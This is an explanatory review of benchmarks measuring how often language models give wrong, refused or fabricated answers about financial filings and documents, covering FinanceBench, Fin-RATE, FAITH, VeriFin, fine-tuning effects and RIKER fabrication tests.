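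*FinanceBench*, by Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, is the best-known test of whether language models get company facts right when given documents. It contains 10,231 questions about 40 US-listed companies, with answers and the pages that support them. One question is what Boeing's cost of goods sold was in fiscal year 2022 (the answer is $63,078 million). Others require a calculation or a judgment, such as whether a company's operating margin is consistent over time.

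In November 2023, the researchers tested four models in 16 configurations on 150 of these questions and graded all 2,400 answers by hand. The table shows the main results. Each index holds embeddings.

| What the model received | Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | GPT-4 Turbo | 14 | 5 | 131 | 26% |
| Passages from one index over all filings | GPT-4 Turbo | 29 | 20 | 101 | 41% |
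| | Llama 2 | 29 | 104 | 17 | 78% |
| Passages from an index of the right filing | GPT-4 Turbo | 75 | 17 | 58 | 18% |
| | Llama 2 | 62 | 81 | 7 | 57% |
| The whole filing in the prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | 118 | 26 | 6 | 18% |
| | Claude 2 | 114 | 32 | 4 | 22% |
| The page or pages with the evidence | GPT-4 Turbo | 128 | 22 | 0 | 15% |

(The paper prints 126 refusals in the first row, but both the row and the paper's overall total require 131.)

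For GPT-4 Turbo, better documents mostly turned refusals into right answers. Wrong answers also rose, from 5 with no document to 22 with the exact page, though some of those 22 were mistakes in reading or calculating, which are a separate problem from fabrication. Among the questions the model answered, the share it got wrong fell from 26% to 15%, but the 26% is based on only 19 answers.

Wrong answers and refusals need separate columns, as the results for Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo show. With the shared index, both models gave the same number of right answers, but when they failed, GPT-4 Turbo usually refused to answer and Llama 2 usually gave a wrong answer.

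### From 19% to 79%

The paper's most quoted result is that GPT-4 Turbo failed on 81% of the questions when it used the shared index. Of those 121 failures, 101 were refusals and 20 were wrong answers, so 81% is not a hallucination rate. With the whole filing in the prompt, the model answered 79% of the same questions correctly.

The shared index covered about 360 filings, including many from the same companies in successive years, with nearly identical headings and tables. A search for Boeing's costs in 2022 could match Boeing's filings for several other years, and the system gives the model only a few passages. If the 2022 income statement is not among them, the model lacks the figures it needs. GPT-4 Turbo usually responded that it could not answer in such cases.

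When the researchers indexed only the filing that a question was about, the search could not return the wrong company or report, and the number of right answers out of 150 rose from 29 to 75. Putting the whole filing in the prompt removed the need to search within it and raised the number to 118. Supplying only the evidence pages raised it to 128, though a difference of ten may be chance. Failing to find the right passage therefore caused many more errors than failing to understand it.

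GPT-4 Turbo's 79% accuracy came from prompts that put the filing before the question. When the question came first, its accuracy fell to 25%, and Claude 2's fell from 76% to 37%. Islam and colleagues suspect that the models failed to use the question when so much text followed it. When the prompt included only the evidence pages instead of the whole filing, the order made little difference.

GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama 2 are obsolete, and their error rates are of little use for judging current products. The comparison between settings remains more useful, because a system still has to find the right filing before it can use it. Islam and colleagues had to cut long filings off after 95,000 to 100,000 tokens, which would no longer be necessary with a model that accepts a million. But the 84 filings behind the 150 questions average about 116,000 tokens and total nearly 10 million, too many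 for even that model to take in at once. A system that covers a whole collection therefore still has to search it, unless the user knows which filing to attach.

### Newer models on the same questions

Newer systems let the model search repeatedly. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe a system built at Microsoft that works roughly like this:

1. The model sends up to five versions of its query to a search engine, which returns short extracts with the title and file name of each document.
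2. The model picks a document and searches inside it for particular words, such as "cost of sales."
3. It opens the text around a promising match and reads up to 1,800 lines.
4. If the passage does not answer the question, it tries another search or another document. Otherwise, it writes the answer.

On the 150 FinanceBench questions, this system got 92% right with GPT-5-mini, compared with 94% when the researchers gave the same model the evidence pages. Repeated searching was therefore nearly as accurate as supplying the right pages, whereas the gap had been wide in 2023. The system used about 115,000 tokens per question, which is 7.8 times as many as a single search used and about the length of an average filing.

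The paper also gives a score of 24% for conventional RAG, which searches once, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 19% in 2023. The results table does not name the model behind the 24%, so some of the gap between 24% and 92% may come from the model rather than the method.

A larger collection seems to make the task harder again. In *Bad Genius* (2026), a study of automatic ways to improve the instructions and tools around a model, GPT-5.4 searched 366 filings for answers to the same 150 questions and averaged 73.2% over five runs. Microsoft's system searched only the 84 filings that contain the answers, while this collection had 282 others that could mislead the search. GPT-5.4 is a stronger model than GPT-5-mini, so the lower score probably comes from the collection, the search tools or the grading. The two tests differ in all three, so we can't tell how much each one matters.

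In the same paper, a program rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score. The first successful change was an instruction to match each figure to the requested fiscal period and the corresponding filing, which raised accuracy by 4.4 points on 30 practice questions. The final version kept this instruction and added other changes. With it, the agent scored 78.2% on 45 new questions, against 76.9% with the original instructions, a difference well within chance. This test does not show that reminding a model to check the fiscal period helps much, though the reminder is sensible.

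The FinanceBench questions and answers have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training. This could inflate all the recent scores, including the 94% score with the evidence pages.

### When the search misses the answer

A search can fail even inside the right report. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from around the world. The six questions per report covered topics such as total revenue, cash flow and business segments. The system split each report into chunks of 1,000 tokens and gave every model the same five chunks for each question.

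For 575 questions (19%), those chunks did not contain everything needed to answer. Average accuracy was 12.0% on these questions and 77.9% on the rest. Failed searches accounted for about half of all wrong or incomplete answers, and a better model could correct few of these.

When the search had worked, the hallucination rate ranged from 0.08% (two of 2,392 answers) for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.0% for Mistral 3. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 76.6%, so nearly a quarter of its answers were wrong or incomplete in some other way. The two measures differ partly because the LLM judge counted a figure as hallucinated only if it was missing from the supplied text. If a model took a real figure from the wrong row or year, the judge recorded an ordinary error.

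Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, 88.4%, compared with 82.8% for people who answered the same kinds of questions. It also judged the answers from most of the models, and this may have favored its own answers.

Even the strong models failed on some questions. Only two of the 20 models gave the right revenue growth for the Indian lender Bajaj Finance in 2023, and six hallucinated. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were among those giving plausible growth rates with no support in the chunks. Spörer attributes this to the report's many tables, which use different fiscal-year conventions.

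### Comparing companies and years

Analysts often need more than one filing, for example to compare two companies' cash positions or to follow one company's sales over several years. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about 2,472 filings from 43 companies. The benchmark has 2,500 questions about a single passage, 2,500 that compare companies and need an average of 5.6 passages each, and 2,500 that follow one company over time and need an average of 3.0.

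Three LLM judges rated each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect, or failed. A partly correct answer leaves out something important but contains no false statement, while an incorrect one contains a factual error or contradiction. Accuracy counts only fully correct answers, so a model can have low accuracy without hallucinating often. The table therefore gives the shares of both correct and incorrect answers when the models received the right passages.

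| | Single passage: correct / incorrect | Comparison of companies: correct / incorrect | One company over time: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92% / 1% | 83% / 3% | 86% / 2% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43% / 15% | 44% / 29% | 44% / 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% / 15% | 29% / 32% | 32% / 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% / 18% | 14% / 32% | 20% / 31% |
| Fin-R1 | 57% / 18% | 3% / 60% | 10% / 62% |
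| Average of all 17 models | 29% / 26% | 10% / 37% | 14% / 35% |

On average, accuracy was 18.6 points lower on comparisons than on single passages, and 14.4 points lower on questions about changes over time. The paper's abstract gives these two drops in the opposite order. GPT-5's accuracy did not fall, but its share of incorrect answers nearly doubled on comparisons. Fin-R1, a model specialized for finance, was the most accurate on single passages but performed very poorly on comparisons. Jiang and colleagues think specialized training on single documents leads such models to guess from familiar financial patterns.

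Even on single passages, these scores are far below the 94% that GPT-5-mini reached on FinanceBench with the evidence pages. *Fin-RATE* questions require more analysis, and an answer that misses one important point does not count as correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions and was one of the judges, but it had no obvious advantage, since it got only 20% of the single-passage questions right. GPT-5, the strongest model overall, was also a judge.

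The judges also recorded the type of each error. In 42,500 answers to comparison questions, they recorded false attributes, such as a result that a company had not reported, 22,885 times. That count is probably too high because one judge was enough to record an error type. On questions about changes over time, 35% of the errors were misreadings of the request, often summaries of each year instead of descriptions of the trend. Another 8% were invented trends, and 5% were facts matched to the wrong period.

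Models still mixed up information when they had the right passages. In one answer, a model attributed an improvement in another company's liquidity, Houston's, to the water company Cadiz, whose cash position had worsened. In another, the model found the correct percentages for a region's share of revenue, 70% in 2022 and 65% in 2023, but swapped the years and reported growth instead of a decline. A check that only confirms that the figures appear in the source would miss this error.

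### The same questions with a search

Jiang and colleagues then made four of the models rely on a search that supplied five passages per question. The table compares the models' accuracy when given the right passages with their accuracy when using the search method that worked best for each model and type of question.

| | Single passage: supplied / searched | Comparison: supplied / searched | Over time: supplied / searched |
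|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.0% / 26.2% | 43.6% / 10.8% | 43.5% / 18.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% / 23.8% | 13.5% / 3.6% | 19.7% / 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.1% / 8.2% | 3.1% / 1.0% | 8.2% / 1.6% |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5% / 10.8% | 3.3% / 1.2% | 9.7% / 3.0% |

The search tests used only 500 questions of each type and left out those that needed more than five passages. GPT-5 also had web access in the first test but apparently not in the second. The exact size of each drop in accuracy is therefore unreliable, but accuracy fell for every model on every type of question.

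The search performed worst on questions that compare companies, because it had to find evidence about every company involved. For 75% of these questions, it found none of the needed passages. The best method put only about 10% of the needed passages among its first ten results, compared with about 45% for questions about a single passage.

GPT-5 sometimes answered correctly even when the search missed the needed passage. On single-passage questions, its best search method placed that passage among the top five results only about a third of the time. If GPT-5 had answered correctly only in those cases, at its usual rate of 43%, its overall accuracy would have been about 14% instead of 26%. It probably found some of the same facts elsewhere in the filings, since companies repeat information, or had learned them in training.

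### The right company and the wrong year

The most deceptive search result is often a passage about the right company from the wrong year. Suppose an index holds Kestrel's annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and a user asks for its revenue in 2025:

1. The income statement in the 2025 report has a line reading "Revenue 412.6 398.2." The column headings, "2025" and "2024," are at the top of the page, and the software has put them in a different chunk.
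2. The 2024 report contains the sentences "Kestrel Pumps' revenue rose to €398.2 million" and "We expect further revenue growth in 2025."
3. The search ranks the passage from the 2024 report first because it contains the company's name, "revenue" and "2025." The line with the right figure contains only one of these and does not make the top five.
4. The model answers that revenue in 2025 was €398.2 million and cites the 2024 report.

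The error would be easy to miss because the company, the figure and the cited page are all real. The figure is only 3.5% too low, so it would count as correct in Shah and colleagues' test, and Spörer's judge would classify it as an error but not a hallucination. A reader who follows the citation will find €398.2 million on the page and has to notice which year the report covers to catch the error.

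The type of search affects how often this happens. For *Fin-RATE*'s questions about changes over time, keyword search found evidence from the right year 94% of the time, and embedding search did so 75% of the time. Passages about revenue in successive years have similar embeddings, while keyword search treats "2024" and "2025" as different words. Embedding search did better on questions comparing companies because companies describe similar matters in different words. Combining the two methods found fewer of the needed passages than keyword search alone, but GPT-5 gave its best answers about changes over time with the combined results.

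A more reliable safeguard is to restrict the search to the right filing before ranking any passages, as FinanceBench's separate indexes did. The system must first identify which filing covers the year in question, but companies name their fiscal years differently. FinanceBench names a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, so a year ending in January 2023 is fiscal 2023, but a retailer may call the same twelve months fiscal 2022. A system that matches only the label will then pick the wrong report and copy figures that are a year off.

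In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) tested Claude using a financial database from Daloopa, the data vendor that employs them. Claude was 5.6 points more accurate on US companies than on others, a gap they attribute to mismatched fiscal periods. Among companies whose fiscal year ends in December, Claude was more accurate on the non-US ones.

In Daloopa's test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 90.8% of questions correctly with Daloopa's database and 19.8% with web search alone. Daloopa was testing its own product, and the answers used for grading came from the same database that the model could search. Other models did much better with web search, and GPT-5.2 reached 70.8%. Claude's search tool returned only short extracts, and in 55% of cases Claude gave up without answering, so much of its low score comes from unanswered questions rather than false figures.

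## Figures read from tables and calculated from them

A model can give the wrong figure even when it has the right report for the right year, because it still has to pick the number out of a table, keep its unit and sign, and often calculate something from it. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested these steps by hiding figures in real annual reports and asking 16 models to restore them from the tables.

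### Hidden figures in annual reports

In an annual report, management's discussion of the results repeats and interprets many figures from the tables. This makes it possible to create test items automatically. For Kestrel Pumps, it would work roughly like this:

1. A program picks a sentence with a figure in it, such as "Revenue rose by 3.6% in 2025," and replaces "3.6%" with a blank.
2. The model receives that sentence, its neighbors and the report's tables (19 on average), along with a hint that the answer is a percentage.
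3. The model explains its reasoning and fills in the blank.
4. A program compares the answer with the original. It treats "$1,230 million" and "$1.23 billion" as equal and allows for rounding.

Some blanks cannot be filled from the tables. To remove them, the researchers had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each blank and kept only those that all three considered answerable. This left 2,406 blanks covering 453 S&P 500 companies. For a smaller set covering nine companies, financial experts judged the blanks instead and found 300 answerable. The three models unanimously accepted only 276 of those 300, so the screening probably removed some hard items from the large set. It may also favor the three models, which were among the 16 tested.

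The items have four levels of difficulty:

- **Direct lookup:** The figure is in a single cell.
- **Comparison:** The model compares one measure across periods or categories, as in revenue growth.
- **Two measures:** The model combines two different measures, as in gross margin.
- **Multi-step:** The model needs three or more measures or a chain of calculations.

The table shows the share of wrong answers for five of the models, first in the large set and then in the small one.

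| | Direct lookup | Comparison | Two measures | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of figures | 1,606 / 212 | 635 / 58 | 135 / 22 | 10 / 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% / 3% | 6% / 9% | 4% / 5% | 10% / 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% / 4% | 17% / 7% | 6% / 18% | 20% / 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% / 6% | 10% / 12% | 22% / 27% | 70% / 63% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10% / 15% | 11% / 29% | 19% / 59% | 30% / 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% / 34% | 59% / 64% | 47% / 68% | 90% / 100% |

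Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors increase with difficulty. The small set mostly supports this, but the large set supports it less clearly, because Gemini 2.5 Pro made more errors there on lookups than on calculations with two measures. Experts assigned the difficulty levels in the small set, while each item in the large set got the level most often chosen by the models that answered it correctly. Of the 2,406 figures in the large set, 20 have no level, presumably because no model got them right.

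The multi-step error rates are very uncertain because they come from so few items. Gemini's 10%, for example, is one mistake in ten. Claude's 17% error rate on comparisons may be a misprint, because its rates by level imply an overall accuracy of about 92%, but the paper gives 95.6%. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) wrongly cites the study as showing that top models fall from 95.6% on simple lookups to near 0% on multivariate calculations. The 95.6% is Claude's overall accuracy, and Claude got eight of the ten multi-step items in the large set right.

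One common mistake was to find the right number but give it the wrong scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million." Correcting only these errors would raise Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

Other mistakes came from misunderstanding the transaction. In one item, a fund bought 90% of a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping center, and the models had to work out what the fund paid. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the price and answered $55.9 million. They ignored the mortgage, which they could have inferred from a table. Gemini 2.5 Pro subtracted about $40 million of debt first and reached the right answer, $20.2 million. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error in the wrong answer, because the multiplication is correct.

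### Six kinds of numerical error

Suppose Kestrel's annual report contains this table, in thousands of euros, with negative numbers in parentheses:

| € thousands | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 412,600 | 398,200 |
| Cost of sales | 289,100 | 274,800 |
| Gross profit | 123,500 | 123,400 |
| Change in cash | (6,400) | 2,900 |

A model could misstate it in at least six ways. The simplest check is to search the table for the figure in the answer.

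| Error | What the model writes | Would a simple check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cell | "Revenue in 2025 was €289.1 million." | No. The number is in the table, so the check must also compare row labels. |
| Wrong period | "Revenue in 2025 was €398.2 million." | No. The check must also compare column headings. |
| Wrong scale | "Revenue in 2025 was €412.6 billion." | Only if the check converts both figures to the same unit. |
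| Wrong sign | "Cash rose by €6.4 million in 2025." | Only if the check reads the parentheses and the word "rose." |
| Faulty arithmetic | "Revenue grew 5.6%, from €398.2 million to €412.6 million." | Yes, by recomputing. The growth was 3.6%. |
| No source | "The order backlog was €96 million." | Yes, in a table this small. A long report may contain a 96 somewhere. |

Only the invented backlog is clearly a fabrication. Searching the table for a figure misses some errors, and it would also wrongly flag the growth rate of 3.6%, which is correct but not in the table.

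*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) lists similar errors and adds another, using the wrong definition of a measure. For example, a model might use profit that includes minority owners' share when the question asks for profit without it. Both figures may appear in the same column under similar names.

### Checking figures without a model

The best figures on simple checks come from Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026), which reanalyzes FinanceBench's human-graded answers. The page names no author. Tesseract Academy is the trading name of Kampakis and Co Ltd, a small British consultancy that sells advice on AI to public bodies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. However, there are good reasons to take its numbers seriously, because it published its code, reproduced FinanceBench's original headline result, and reported several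 checks that failed. The underlying answers come from 2023 models.

The analysis covers 1,617 answers that gave a figure, of which 31.2% were wrong.

| An answer is flagged if | Share of answers flagged | Flagged answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| its stated arithmetic is false | 1.4% | 90.9% | 4.0% |
| its figure is missing from the evidence page | 39.5% | 45.5% | 57.4% |
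| its figure is missing from the whole filing | 4.1% | 27.3% | 3.6% |

False arithmetic is a strong sign of a wrong answer, but it is rare. The percentages correspond to about 20 wrong answers out of 22 flagged for false arithmetic, so the true share of flagged answers that are wrong could plausibly be from 72% to 97%. A system could automatically block flagged answers, but would still let through 96% of the wrong answers.

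Searching the evidence page for each answer catches far more errors, but more than half of the answers it flags are right, because many correct answers are calculated and do not appear on the page. Withholding all flagged answers would raise the accuracy of the answers given from 68.8% to 78.0%, but it would remove nearly 40% of the answers.

Searching the whole filing for a figure does not help identify wrong answers. A typical filing contains 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the evidence page, so a wrong figure usually matches one by chance. The answers flagged by this search were slightly less likely to be wrong than the average answer.

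Tesseract Academy also tried to reduce false alarms by accepting any figure that simple arithmetic could produce from the numbers in the evidence. This rule accepted 629 of the 638 flagged answers, including nearly all the wrong ones, because when the evidence contains dozens of numbers, some combination of them almost always matches the figure in the answer. The checks for wrong scale flagged too few answers to show whether they work.

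The 57.4% is probably too optimistic for everyday use because FinanceBench marks the right evidence page for each question, while a real system has to check against the page the model used. If the model wrongly took Kestrel's revenue from the 2024 report, the figure would pass the check because it appears on that page.

### Checking against tagged data

A stricter check also has to confirm what a figure measures and which period it covers. US-listed companies already supply this information by tagging figures in their filings in a machine-readable format called XBRL. VeriFin uses the tags to check an answer roughly as follows:

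1. A language model proposes which measures, period and formula the question requires.
2. The software looks up the tagged values for those measures and that period, ignoring the figures in the answer.
3. It accepts a formula only if it comes from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions.
4. A program calculates the result and compares it with the answer, allowing only for rounding.
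5. If a value or formula is missing or ambiguous, the system abstains.

Qwen3-30B answered 600 questions. VeriFin accepted 304 of its correct answers and none of its wrong ones, while an LLM judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same kind of tagged data that VeriFin uses, which gives VeriFin an advantage. VeriFin also accepted none of 21 wrong answers to FinanceBench questions, but that is a small sample. It would not work on a private company's spreadsheet, which has no such tags.

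Language models used as checkers can also raise false alarms. Panda asked models to find inconsistencies in the financial statements of 43 large US companies, some of which had one altered figure. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the unaltered statements as wrong. The best run had no false alarms and found every altered figure when the numbers were exact, but it found only 79% when they were rounded as in realistic reports.

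### Calculating with code

Newer models still make many mistakes when they calculate without code. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on synthetic spreadsheets modeled on those of private equity funds and converted to plain text. The three best were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the last two with extended reasoning. Together they got 93.6% of simple lookups right, 76.2% of questions that required totals, averages or maximums, and 33.3% of questions about the median ratio of debt to earnings. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's overall accuracy from 57.7% to 80.4%.

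The researchers, most of whom work at the Swiss company Qubera, suggest having the model extract the figures and a program do the calculations. They did not test this, but *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 95 annual reports from 19 Chinese liquor companies. Models calculated 14 measures, such as profit margins and return on equity, either by reasoning in prose or by extracting the inputs and writing a Python program. The table shows the accuracy of each method.

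| | Qwen3-235B: prose / code | GPT-oss-120B: prose / code | Qwen3-32B: prose / code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one figure | 92.6% / 90.5% | 92.6% / 92.6% | 92.6% / 68.4% |
| Calculating from one statement | 74.6% / 79.7% | 80.4% / 78.0% | 51.1% / 60.4% |
| Combining several statements | 29.3% / 42.7% | 42.1% / 59.8% | 12.6% / 26.5% |
| Average of all 14 measures | 59.7% / 67.3% | 67.6% / 72.6% | 40.3% / 48.9% |

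Code helped most with calculations that combined several statements. It made the smaller Qwen model much less accurate at simple copying, probably because writing a program added chances for error and copying involves no arithmetic for code to improve. The code method also included a separate extraction step and up to three rounds of correction, which may account for part of the gain.

Python divides correctly, so most of the remaining errors must come from elsewhere, such as the choice of figures or formula, or the scanned text. A program that subtracts Kestrel's 2024 cost of sales from its 2025 revenue runs without an error message but returns a gross profit of €137.8 million instead of €123.5 million. Even with code, no model calculated more than 25.3% of inventory turnover days correctly. This measure requires averaging two years' inventory from one statement and taking the cost of sales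 from another.

More elaborate systems have the same problem. *MoCA-Agent* (2026) describes a system that checks individual claims, writes and runs a Python program, and then checks the program. The system scored 78.3% on FinQA, which tests calculations from earnings reports, and 71.2% on MultiHiertt, which also uses financial tables.

### Why training on financial text can make errors more common

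Companies sometimes fine-tune a general model, training it further on examples from their own field. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested how this affects the figures in financial summaries. They fine-tuned two versions of Mistral-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one on about 1,000 examples of financial writing and the other on about 3,500 examples that also included financial questions and calculations.

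The models summarized 240 short texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 taken from real annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, though some had percentages. A program looked for unsupported statements at three levels of detectability:

- **Overt:** an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion," which a program can find by its format.
- **Covert but explicit:** an amount without a currency, such as "3.3 billion," which the program has to compare with the source.
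- **Covert and implicit:** a claim without a number, such as "maintained stable debt levels," which requires understanding the text.

The table shows the share of summaries flagged at each level.

| | Overt | Covert but explicit | Covert and implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Tuned on financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Also tuned on questions and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

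(The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last model's overt rate, but its tables give 90.8%.)

Most of the program's flags on the original model's output were false alarms, in which the model had correctly repeated an amount or description from the source. The rates for covert errors are much less reliable than those for overt ones. On a sample that two people also labeled, the program missed 1% of the overt errors but nearly half of the errors at each of the other levels.

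The tuned models often invented amounts when the source had none. One real excerpt gave 142% growth in data center revenue but no amounts of money. The original model repeated the 142%. The model tuned on financial writing reported company revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million.

Li and Liu attribute this to memorized templates. The tuned models had learned to include revenue, growth and cash flow in a financial summary, and they filled in familiar values whether or not the source contained any. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries from the model tuned on financial writing, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of those from the other tuned model. Neither phrase appeared in the original model's summaries.

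They also argue that training on calculations made the problem worse. To rule out the amount of training as the cause, they trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and its overt rate was only 64.6%. But on synthetic texts this model repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented figures. The model with the 90.8% rate was also trained on financial questions, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the calculations. It does show that adding calculations to the training did not stop the model from inventing figures.

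With 240 test items, the gap between 5.4% and 82.5% is far too large to be due to chance. The results may not generalize, mainly because the study used one small model, one method of fine-tuning and largely synthetic training data. A larger model or more varied examples could give very different rates. The study is good evidence that financial fine-tuning can cause a model to invent figures, but it does not show how often commercial financial models do so. A company that tunes its own model could easily test for the problem by having it summarize texts that contain no amounts.

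## Questions that the supplied documents do not answer

Li and Liu's fine-tuned models invented amounts when the source text had none. General models can do the same when a user asks about something missing from the files, such as a termination clause in a contract without one. The model should decline to answer in such cases. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measures how often 35 open-weight models invent an answer instead. The study used 172 billion tokens because the models reread the full set of documents for every question.

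### Documents generated from a database

Most tests of this kind start with real documents, and people or a language model then work out the right answers. Roig's method, called RIKER, starts with the answers. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes it in detail:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies and properties, and records how they are connected.
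2. It turns the records into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, using templates with varied wording. An agent who closes a lease can also appear in a field report and an evaluation.
3. It takes questions and their answers from the database, such as the monthly rent on one lease or the number of leases a landlord has.
4. The model receives all the documents and a question, and a program compares its reply with the database.

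No language model writes the documents or grades the replies. The documents are also new, so a model cannot have seen them in training.

Some of the questions are traps, of two kinds:

- **Absent person or company:** The question is about a name that fits in with the others but appears in none of the documents. The right reply is "Unknown."
- **Absent field:** The question asks, for example, for the pet deposit on a lease that has no pet clause. The right reply is "N/A."

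The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong. Roig does not report separate rates for the two kinds of trap, although they can produce different errors. For example, a model that takes a pet deposit from another lease has not invented the figure.

### Fabrication at three context lengths

The table shows the lowest fabrication rate that each model achieved at any setting.

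| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 78.3% | 85.8% | not tested |
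| Median of all models tested at that length | 25.8% (35 models) | 30.1% (26 models) | 41.0% (11 models) |
| Median of the 11 models tested at all three lengths | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

At the shortest length, the best model fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions, and the median model did so for about a quarter of them. At 200,000 tokens, every model fabricated answers to more than 10%.

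Only 11 models were tested at 200,000 tokens, and they did not include the five with the lowest rates at 32,000, so the result at 200,000 looks worse than it should. Only two of the 11, Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6, had rates below 10% even at the shortest length. The last row of the table is a fairer comparison because it follows the same models throughout. Their median rate hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled at 200,000.

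The longer sets also contain more documents, so length alone may not be the cause. In the 2025 version of the test, the shortest set had 110 documents and the longest had 637. A longer set has more names that resemble the missing one, and more leases with a pet deposit that the model could report by mistake. Roig did not test the same documents padded with irrelevant text, which would separate the two effects. Either way, a user with a question about one lease is probably better off attaching only that lease.

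A model that does well at one context length may do badly at another. GLM 4.6 was among the best models at 32,000 tokens but fabricated answers to more than two-thirds of the trap questions at 200,000. It failed in the same way in the 2025 study, so the result was probably not due to chance.

The rates of individual models are not precise to a tenth of a percentage point. Qwen3 Next had a rate of 19.9% in a follow-up test with 600 trap questions in the 2025 study, compared with 7.0% in 2026. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate both times, at 2.1% and 1.2%. The 2026 figures are also best cases, because Roig chose the most favorable setting for each model after seeing the results.

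### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts stated in a single document, but it fabricated answers to 53% of the trap questions. (The 49.5% in the table is from the setting that minimized fabrication.) GLM 4.5 Air answered 91% of the single-document questions correctly and fabricated answers to only 6% of the trap questions.

A test with only answerable questions would rate these two models as nearly equal, because it cannot penalize a model for answering when it should abstain. FinanceBench, for example, contains only questions about facts that are in the filings, so a high score there does not show that a model will abstain when a figure is missing.

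This difference matters more when more of the questions have no answer in the documents. Suppose a lawyer checks a contract against a list of 40 standard terms, and 20 of them are absent. At the rates above, Llama 3.1 70B would invent about 11 terms and GLM 4.5 Air about one. If only two terms were absent, Llama would invent one on average, and the lawyer might not notice the problem for some time.

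Neither a model's size nor its family reliably predicts how often it fabricates, so it is safer to test the particular model. Llama 3.1 had a fabrication rate of 40% with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. Roig argues that resistance to fabrication comes from training, and that family predicts it better than size. But rates also varied within families. The Qwen models ranged from 7% to 57%, and GLM 4.7, a later version of the best model, had a rate of 16%.

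### The effect of temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token. Companies often use zero for factual work to try to reduce errors. Roig tested temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 on 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%.

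Roig's 53% figure does not support the conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. It is the share of combinations in which one of three higher temperatures produced the least fabrication, and that share would be about 75% if temperature made no difference. Zero was best in the other 47%, nearly twice the 25% expected by chance.

Temperature usually makes little difference to accuracy. At 32,000 tokens, the gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was typically about two percentage points. The stronger argument against a temperature of zero is that it can make a model repeat itself endlessly. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14% of its replies at temperature zero, compared with 2% at 1.0.

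### How far the RIKER rates apply

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. The company has an interest in showing that businesses need to choose and check their models carefully, but it did not make any of the models in the test. Nobody else has yet replicated the results with a different method.

The template documents are cleaner than most real files, with no scanning errors and no contradictions between them, which probably makes a missing fact easier to notice. However, the test also asks for replies in a fixed format, and one of Roig's examples is "Reply with only the number." If a trap question included that instruction, it might push a model toward inventing a number. *PhantomFill* (2026), a test with more than 4,500 trials, found that models invent entries when a form requires an answer.

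The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and none were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It therefore shows how much models can differ and how badly some fail, but it does not give an error rate for the products most professionals use.

### Metrics missing from company transcripts

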